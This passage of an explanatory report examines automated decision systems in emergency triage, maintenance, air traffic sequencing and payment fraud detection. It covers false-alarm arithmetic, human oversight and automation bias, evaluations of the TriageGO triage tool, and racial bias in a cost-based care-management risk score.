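# Automated decisions in patient triage, maintenance, air traffic sequencing and payment fraud detection: failures, accountability and safeguards

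## Four kinds of automated decision and how they go wrong

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or strongly shapes, what happens to a person, a machine, an aircraft or a payment. Hospitals use such systems to rank patients by urgency, factories and railways to choose when a machine goes in for repair, air traffic centres to order incoming flights, and banks to stop payments that look fraudulent. The people affected seldom know that software was involved. Some of these systems apply fixed rules written by an engineer or a doctor. Others use machine learning, in which software derives statistical patterns from past cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds as automated decision-making. This section does the same, because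 some of the best-documented failures in these four fields came from simple rules with no AI.

### The four tasks

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, the inputs are the patient's complaint, age and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, sometimes with earlier medical records. The output is an urgency level, or a warning that the patient may be about to deteriorate. A nurse usually acts on the output, and does so quickly. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a qualitative study from China, puts the time for gathering the information and classifying a patient at three to five minutes. A mistake is called under-triage if the urgency level is lower than the patient's condition calls for, and over-triage if it is higher.

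Maintenance software uses sensor readings (temperature, vibration, electric current), hours of use and repair history. In predictive maintenance, operators service equipment when the data suggest it will soon fail, rather than at fixed intervals. The software issues an alert or estimates how much life a part has left, and a planner or engineer decides whether to stop the machine. They often have days or weeks to decide, but an overheating bearing on a moving train may leave the crew only minutes.

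An arrival manager is software that proposes a landing order and landing times for aircraft approaching an airport. It uses radar positions, flight plans, aircraft types, wind and the runways in use, and recalculates as these change. Controllers see the proposed sequence on a screen and turn it into instructions on speed, heading and height, usually within minutes. They do not have to follow the proposal. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a paper from a research project involving the UK air traffic company NATS, controllers around the world use a broad range of support tools, but no system automates their decisions.

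Of the four systems, a fraud filter has the least time to decide. When a customer pays by card, the filter receives the amount, the merchant, the place, the device and the account's past behaviour, and returns a result while the customer waits at the till. The bank's software then approves the payment, declines it or holds it for a further check, normally before any employee has seen it. There are too many payments for employees to check each one first. Banque de France's *Payments statistics* reports 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 57% of them by card, which comes to roughly 260 million card payments a day.

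### From data to action

The four tasks have much the same structure. A rule or model turns data into a category or a risk score, a number that expresses how likely or how serious an outcome is. When a score or reading reaches a set threshold, the system acts or raises an alert, for example by moving a patient up the queue, stopping a machine or declining a payment. A person can, or should be able to, override the result. Triage and air traffic sequencing fit this pattern less closely. A five-level triage scale has four thresholds, while a simple fraud filter has one. An arrival manager ranks aircraft instead of flagging them, so its typical mistake is a poor sequence rather than a false alarm.

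Things can go wrong at any of these points. A sensor may be missing, a record may be out of date, or the threshold may be wrong for the population it now serves. The choice between rules and machine learning also matters. Amiot and Potier, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, contrast older clinical decision aids, whose rules or scoring systems experts define, with models that learn associations from large amounts of data. The learned models may find relationships that the experts overlooked, but it is harder to see why they gave a particular patient low priority. Rules are easier to inspect but may fail in cases the experts did not foresee.

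Deployers (the organisations that use a system, as distinct from the provider that makes it) often expect the software to hand such odd cases to a person. The EDPS lists this as a common false assumption. A system may have no mechanism for passing a decision on, even when it registers high uncertainty.

### Rare events and false alarms

Much of the trouble with these systems comes from arithmetic and would remain even if the software worked exactly as designed. A false positive is a case the system flags when nothing is wrong, such as an honest payment that it blocks. A false negative is a problem the system misses, such as a failing bearing that stays in service. The number of each depends on the quality of the system and on the base rate, which is how common the problem is.

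Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A filter catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Let through | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are right, or about 8%. The other 92% fall on honest customers. The general formula is

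share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × w),

where b is the base rate, d the share of fraud that the filter detects, and w the share of honest payments that it wrongly flags. With b at 0.001, even a small w outweighs a large d, because there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Overall accuracy is no guide here. This filter classifies 98.99% of all payments correctly, and a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

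Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table below shows the filter described above, and the rates in the outer rows are illustrative.

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Honest payments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags readily) | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
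| High (flags rarely) | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold stops 70 more frauds but blocks 39,960 more honest payments, about 570 for each extra fraud stopped. Moving from the middle to the high threshold spares 8,991 honest customers but lets 200 more frauds through. No threshold eliminates both errors; that would require a score that separates fraud from honest payments more sharply. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much each party's losses count, and somebody in the organisation makes that decision, knowingly or not.

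Real fraud is rarer than in the example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), found that 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or about 150 in a million. At that rate the same filter would make 135 correct flags and almost 10,000 wrong ones, so little more than 1% of its flags would be right. The share of fraud that a filter faces will be somewhat higher, because the reported figures probably leave out some attempts that filters stopped. By value the fraud rate was 0.033%, about double the rate by number, so the average fraudulent payment was about twice the size of the average card payment. A bank can allow for this by setting a lower threshold for flagging large payments.

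The same arithmetic applies to a sepsis warning or a bearing alarm, but the consequences of an error differ. A wrongly declined card embarrasses most customers, but it is a serious problem for someone who cannot pay the rent. Over-triage takes a bed or a doctor's time from another patient, while under-triage can leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room. A needless inspection loses some hours of production. Hospitals may therefore understandably accept many false alarms where a factory would not, though answering them takes up staff attention.

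### Advice, veto and acting alone

People can work with such a system in three ways. The system can advise a person who makes the decision, so nothing happens until the nurse assigns the urgency level or the controller speaks to the pilot. The system's choice can take effect unless someone vetoes it, as when software books a machine for repair and the planner may cancel the booking. Or the system can act alone, as when a fraud filter declines a card, and people get involved only afterwards, perhaps because the customer has complained. The arrangement depends on the workplace as much as on the software. One hospital may show a risk score to the nurse as a second opinion, while another may let the same score set the order of the queue.

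A system meant only to advise can end up making the decision in practice. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally takes but that largely follow the system's recommendation. It says that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decision is automated and supervise it accordingly. The power to override a system can also have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

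Following Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective human oversight: a means of intervening, access to the information needed to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre that illustrate why intentions matter. The 1,400 participants, all professionals in hiring and lending, were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out another difficulty in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

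That conclusion is strongest when the check has to happen in real time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework with at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight reviews results in bulk, over days or weeks, and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. People can't review every payment in real time, so fraud detection has to rely mostly on systemic oversight, in which someone counts the legitimate payments that were blocked and adjusts the filter's threshold. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be more formal when the risk to the people affected is higher.

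### Automation bias

Even a person with time, information and authority may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines two forms of it, errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because no alert came, and errors of commission, in which the user acts on a wrong output.

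A randomised trial in Pakistan tested the second form on doctors in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use and critical evaluation of AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the other, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis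 was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate the two. However, only half of the cases in the flawed group contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the clean cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice the average. The cases were also fictitious, so nobody's health depended on the answers.

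Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias in 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets did a target identification task, then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to bias than a comparison group of 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The academy's training may explain the difference, although the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited. The experiment also measured the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice in favour of their own judgement. The researchers give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct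 identification of it as civilian. A safeguard that only makes staff more suspicious may therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

Professionals doing their own jobs also seem susceptible to automation bias, although the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong,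 the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

Doubt does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong recommendations either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. Effort is part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Time pressure may also contribute, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence as mixed.

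A system's track record also affects how closely people check it. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Users of a good arrival manager may therefore become less vigilant, while reviewers of a filter whose flags are 92% false are likely to start dismissing flags with little scrutiny. Better displays may help a little. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, those who saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The ratings came from three other language models, so this remedy also relies on trust in software.

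### Four questions for every case

The failures in these fields range from a hospital risk score to a bank's handling of frozen accounts, and four questions make them comparable.

According to Gaube and colleagues, whether an overseer notices an error depends on whether the relevant information reaches them, whether they detect it, and whether they interpret it correctly. False positives tend to be easier to notice than false negatives. A customer whose card is wrongly declined will ring the bank, but a patient given too low an urgency level has no way of knowing it, and the nurse's screen shows nothing unusual.

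Noticing a wrong decision is of little use without the authority and skill to correct it while correction is still possible. An air traffic controller can ignore a proposed landing order at once, whereas a customer may see that a payment block is mistaken and have no power to lift it.

Responsibility for a failure can fall on the provider, the deployer or the employee nearest to the decision, and it can easily end up with the employee. *Psychological safety and perceived risk*, a study of emergency nurses, notes that they remain accountable for the final triage decision even when a complex model produced the recommendation. Sometimes the person affected bears the loss. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024 and around 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud.

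What safeguard followed? It may be a new threshold, a second check, a repaired rule, a duty to report, or nothing. The answers to the other three questions show whether the change closed an oversight gap, which is a point where nobody has the duty or nobody has the means to notice, correct or answer for a system's error. For example, giving a nurse more training does not close the gap if the fault lies in data the nurse never sees.

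## Emergency department triage: the TriageGO decision aid

TriageGO is a machine learning tool that suggests an urgency level for each patient who arrives at an emergency department. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore developed it. By late 2022, several hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system and others in Florida and Connecticut were using it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). It supports or replaces the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a manual method that most American emergency nurses use.

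### How a nurse assigns a level

The ESI is a flowchart that sorts patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). It needs no software. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. The nurse works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient gets level 1.
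2. Is the patient likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need before staff can admit, transfer or discharge them? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, while a blood test plus a chest X-ray counts as two. Tablets and crutches do not count.
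4. Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse consider a higher level.

The third question is a forecast of workload, which is why the middle level is crowded. Anyone who is in no obvious danger but needs two kinds of test or treatment is assigned to level 3. According to ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023), an article by two of TriageGO's developers, Jeremiah Hinson and Scott Levin, 50% to 70% of all emergency patients are in this level. Staff see level 1 and 2 patients within minutes and often send level 4 and 5 patients to a separate fast track, while level 3 patients wait.

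Hinson and Levin compare two people with chest pain and similar vital signs, a healthy 20-year-old and a 70-year-old with diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. They argue that the ESI would put both at level 3, with the same priority. The example is a little unfair to the ESI, since the handbook lists chest pain that suggests a heart attack as a level 2 case. But a level 2 rating depends on the nurse recognising the possible heart attack, and the handbook cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate on the second question.

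The largest study of ESI errors, by Dana Sax and colleagues, covered more than 5 million visits to 21 hospitals. *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* (Brooks, 2024) reports that nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. Because few patients are critically ill, a low overall rate of under-triage can hide frequent errors among them. Only 66% of patients who needed a life-stabilising intervention had received level 1 or 2. More training would also still leave many patients in level 3, the middle level. When Sax's team applied objective ESI criteria to the same visits, 59.7% were still level 3, according to ACEP Now. Errors also affect some groups more than others. The handbook cites studies in which nurses gave Black patients less urgent levels than white patients, and others that found under-triage of older people.

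### How TriageGO reaches a suggestion

TriageGO uses information that nurses already collect. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint and vital signs, and the software adds the active medical problems listed in the patient's electronic record. *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (Teeple, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes three random forest models that then run in parallel. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past patients. The software combines the trees' answers into one probability. The first model estimates the risk that the patient will die in hospital or go to intensive care, the second estimates the chance of an emergency procedure within 12 hours of leaving the department, and the third estimates the chance of admission to hospital.

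Thresholds then convert the three probabilities into one level. The risks of a critical outcome and of an emergency procedure determine levels 1 and 2, and the chance of admission separates levels 3, 4 and 5. In the version that Teeple and colleagues studied, a risk of 15% or more for either a critical outcome or an emergency procedure puts a patient in level 1. If the estimates are accurate, about 85 of every 100 patients at that threshold will not have the predicted outcome. The designers evidently preferred over-triaging those patients to missing the other 15.

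The result appears in the nurse's normal software within seconds. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) that the screen shows the suggested level and the main reasons for it in ordinary language. The reasons come from Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, so the nurse can see, for example, whether age or a low oxygen reading raised the risk most.

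The nurse then accepts the suggestion or enters a different level. Levin and colleagues write that nurses keep their autonomy. Hinson told Brooks, however, that most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from the suggestion. Under that rule, a nurse who judges a patient to be level 2 cannot enter that level if the tool suggests level 4. The limit presumably keeps levels consistent, but it restricts nurses most when they disagree most with the software, which is when a second opinion matters.

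The developers first tested the method on records of 172,726 past visits, comparing its triage levels with those nurses had assigned under the ESI (*Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes*, 2018). The model would have moved 14,326 level 3 patients to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% had needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of all level 3 patients. The model could therefore identify sicker patients within this large group, but the test could not show whether nurses would act on its suggestions.

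### The study at three Yale emergency departments

Taylor, Levin and colleagues tested TriageGO in use at three emergency departments of Yale New Haven Health, a health system in Connecticut, and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025 as *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. The departments adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before and after adoption at each site. Levin and colleagues reused the data in a 2026 economic analysis and reported the number of visits at each triage level.

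| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (high urgency) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 (low urgency) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The main change was that nurses placed over 12,000 more patients in the least urgent levels, 4 and 5. The number in the two most urgent levels stayed about the same, although total visits had risen. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that drop to the tool.

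Nurses using the tool were also better at recognising patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report that quotes the study at length. The sickest patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each suggestion. Those who usually agreed generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. Taylor and colleagues warn against concluding that nurses should agree more often, because the high-agreement group may have been better nurses who knew when the software was right. Pressing everyone to agree could add automation bias and remove the judgement that made the best nurses better than the model.

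The people who evaluated TriageGO have close ties to it. Levin co-founded Stocastic, the company that first sold it, and Hinson was its chief medical officer. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company owned by the Danaher Corporation, bought Stocastic in 2022, and another Danaher company, Radiometer, now sells the tool. In their 2026 disclosures, Levin and Hinson report that they work for a Danaher company and that they and Johns Hopkins University have a right to royalties. Taylor and a Yale co-author, Rohit Sangal, report research funding from Beckman Coulter. Danaher also paid for the economic analysis. No group without a financial interest has yet reproduced the figures, though these ties don't make them wrong.

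The study's design leaves doubts that better disclosure would not remove. There was no control group of departments without the tool, so anything else that changed between the two periods, including the seasons, could have affected the results. If the 180-day periods ran immediately before and after each start date, winter and spring were compared with summer and autumn at the earliest site, and autumn and winter with spring and summer at the latest. At the earliest site, the "before" period would also have included the Covid winter of 2020–21, when intensive care beds were scarce. That could account for part of the two hours, since transfer to intensive care depends on a free bed as well as on triage. Adjusting for known factors helps but cannot rule this out.

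More important for safety, the researchers did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. The tool's largest effect was to move people into less urgent levels, where an error means under-triage. A patient sent home with a missed diagnosis may return days later or go to another hospital, which the study would not have captured. Hinson (2023) reports that greater use of levels 4 and 5 at Johns Hopkins did not increase risk for those patients. This is encouraging, but the evidence again comes from the tool's developers.

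Hospitals also have a financial reason to want faster triage. Levin and colleagues calculate that revenue at the three Yale departments rose by $15.4 million as they treated 9.6% more patients. About $12.6 million of that was extra margin if most costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. Both estimates assume that the tool made room for the additional patients, but many of them may have come anyway as the pandemic ended.

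### Evidence from other tools

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, by the emergency physician Erkan Boğa, seems at first to offer much stronger evidence. Boğa (2026) reports no financial ties to any of the systems he compared. Over 23 days in 2024, nurses at a busy public hospital in Istanbul triaged 18,000 adults, a third each with Infermedica, the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, a manual method common in Europe. Infermedica, made by a Polish company of the same name, takes the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, presents follow-up questions and recommends an urgency category. Some hospitals also supply vital signs.

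| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Triage errors | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 10) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. Effects this large would be remarkable for any change in triage, and more so here because Boğa excluded patients who were unstable or needed immediate lifesaving care.

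There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Boğa describes the study as both randomised and observational, and the ethics committee's approval is dated June 2025, seven months after the last patient visit. Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, yet the table of errors counts 6,000 patients in each. An error rate of 0.93% would mean 2.8 charts out of 300, which is impossible. The satisfaction table also counts 6,000 patients per group, although only 12,800 of the 18,000 answered the survey. Oddly, no satisfaction score was below 8 in the Infermedica group or above 8 in the Manchester group. Boğa also cautions that the study cannot establish cause and effect. Until someone explains these discrepancies or repeats the comparison, the study adds little to the case for triage software.

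A test at the Mount Sinai health system in New York had more modest and more believable results, though the model was the hospital group's own. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes how more than 500 nurses in seven hospitals predicted at triage whether patients would need admission. Researchers compared their predictions with those of a model trained on over a million past visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The published rates imply that about one patient in five was admitted, so predicting "no admission" for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients correctly identified, is more informative, and it was 64.8% for the nurses and 70.8% for the model.

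Adding the nurse's prediction did not improve the model's. This appears to conflict with the Yale finding that some nurses outperform the software, but the two studies measured different things. Predicting admission is mostly useful for planning beds, and nurses' judgment may matter more in spotting the rare patient about to collapse.

There is little evidence on whether AI triage systems in general improve patient outcomes. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients.

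### Patients with incomplete records

TriageGO depends on the medical history in the electronic record, which is often missing. Teeple and colleagues examined 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2016 and 2017. For more than a third of them, the list of active medical problems was empty at triage. Diabetes appears as a zero in the data both when a patient doesn't have it and when nobody has recorded it. Hinson told Brooks that the model can detect a completely empty history and treat it as uncertain. When a list is partly filled, there is no such sign that information is missing, so the patient may look healthier than they are.

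To measure the effect, the researchers ran the model twice on the same visits, once with the list as it stood at triage and once with the fuller list from the end of the visit. They compared the results using the c-statistic, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The fuller list raised the c-statistic by 0.027 to 0.058. The improvement was similar for Black and white patients on this measure, and slightly greater for white patients on some others.

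This does not settle whether missing records disadvantage Black patients. The method can detect only the gaps that staff filled during the visit, and 24.1% of Black patients still had an empty list at the end, compared with 20.4% of white patients. The fuller list may also include conditions that began after triage, which would exaggerate the benefit of complete records. Several of the researchers, including Levin and Hinson, helped develop TriageGO, so the study was not an outside audit, though it did look for a weakness in the product.

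Following the criteria of the original evaluation, the study excluded children, patients with psychiatric complaints and anyone with a missing vital sign. Its results therefore cannot be assumed to apply to those groups. Boğa's comparison also excluded psychiatric and pregnant patients.

### When triage software is a medical device

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating patients is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets four conditions:

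- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

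The last condition is the hardest for a triage tool to meet. In guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA regards urgency as a problem because a clinician under time pressure may have no real chance to review the reasoning. It also recommends that makers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language. TriageGO's list of reasons helps a nurse spot an obvious mistake, such as a mistyped pulse, but it is not enough to check how three random forests weighed dozens of factors, especially in the few minutes that triage allows. Such a tool therefore has a weaker claim to the exemption than software that suggests tests before a routine appointment.

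The 2026 revision relaxed the rules in one respect. The FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Triage may not fit this description well, since two competent nurses can reasonably disagree about whether a patient is level 2 or level 3.

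The classification also matters after a tool goes on sale. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Makers of exempt software have no such duty, so regulators could miss a pattern of under-triage spread across many hospitals.

### Who is liable for a wrong level

If a patient is harmed, US courts will generally apply the ordinary law of negligence. They ask whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful triage nurse would have with the same information. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs, and it can also be at fault itself, for example if it installed a tool without testing it or ignored reports of errors. The patient may also have a product liability claim against the tool's maker, which will point out that a nurse made the final decision.

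Following a wrong suggestion does not automatically protect a nurse, particularly if the patient was visibly worse than the suggested level implied. A nurse who overrides a correct suggestion is not necessarily negligent, but the record will show that the software recommended a higher level and the nurse chose a lower one. A cautious nurse may conclude that accepting the suggestion is the safer choice for the nurse, regardless of its effect on the patient. If hospital rules prevent the nurse from moving more than one level, the case for holding the hospital responsible is stronger, because the nurse could not enter the level they thought right.

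It is still uncertain how courts will divide responsibility when software contributes to an error. Boğa calls shared liability between clinicians, hospitals and developers an unresolved question, and recommends that hospitals record each software output and leave the final decision to clinicians. The Emergency Nurses Association, which publishes the manual triage rules known as the ESI, already uses its handbook to disclaim liability for what course participants do, on the ground that applying the ESI takes professional judgement.

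### What hospitals do to catch errors

Besides the override, the main safeguard is that developers train TriageGO on each hospital's own past patients and adjust its thresholds to local conditions. This reduces the risk that a model trained on one population will misjudge another. But it also means that hospitals using TriageGO run different models, so good results at Yale do not remove the need to check the tool elsewhere. However, if doctors at a hospital were slow to send some patients to intensive care, a model that learns from their decisions will underestimate those patients' risk.

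TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts tried another machine learning tool, KATE, in two emergency departments before extending it to the rest, and had to overcome scepticism among its nurses. KATE's maker, Mednition, partners with the Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the ESI.

Under-triage is difficult to notice at the time, so hospitals also need to find out what happened to patients later. Hinson says that outcome data at Johns Hopkins go to the managers responsible for quality and nursing. He told Brooks that nurses should hear when a patient they placed in level 4 soon went to intensive care, or came back two days after discharge with a serious diagnosis. Such feedback does not require machine learning. Chris Dellinger, who runs an emergency department in West Virginia and was president of the Emergency Nurses Association in 2024, reviews several charts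 with the triage nurses every month.

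## Hospital risk scores: care management and sepsis alerts

Most of the evidence on TriageGO comes from people with a financial stake in it. Outside researchers have tested two other hospital scores, one that selected patients for extra care and one that warned of sepsis. Both are machine learning in the broad sense, since their makers fitted a formula to past patients' records. Both were already in wide use when studies criticizing them appeared.

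### A score that predicted cost

High-risk care management programmes give closer attention to people with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software reaches 70 million US patients a year. The paper did not name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a UnitedHealth company.

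The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past spending, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically referred patients with scores in the top 3% to the programme.

Cost was a proxy target, a quantity that software predicts in place of the one its users care about. The users cared about need, which is hard to measure, whereas insurers record every payment in the same unit for every patient. Sicker people cost more on average, and health systems hoped the programmes would save money, so cost must have looked like a sensible choice.

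But spending also depends on access to care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the help more. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* lists insurance coverage, referral patterns and how readily clinicians respond as reasons cost reflects more than illness.

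The programme treats patients with the same score alike, so they should be equally ill on average. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing Black and white patients at each score on their number of active chronic conditions and on signs of poorly controlled illness, such as high blood pressure. Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

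To estimate how many Black patients the programme overlooked, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the study's best-known result.

The researchers separately tested the effect of changing what the software predicts by training new models on the same kind of data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target thus nearly doubled the share but left it well short of the 46.5% that people often attribute to this change. One likely reason for the shortfall is that a diagnosis also depends on seeing a doctor, so a count of recorded conditions still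 understates illness in people with poor access to care.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer's team cautioned that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic centre and might not apply elsewhere. But the algorithm's maker found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to that centre. The maker and the researchers then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal risk scores by 84%.

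A standard accuracy check would not have caught the problem, because the score predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. That paper also tests a way of comparing possible targets before anyone builds a full model. The test used records from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, so the comparison can be done with little data. It still depends on someone thinking to compare cost with another measure of need.

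### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but a hospital patient who develops it may at first look only slightly worse. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American maker of electronic health records, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

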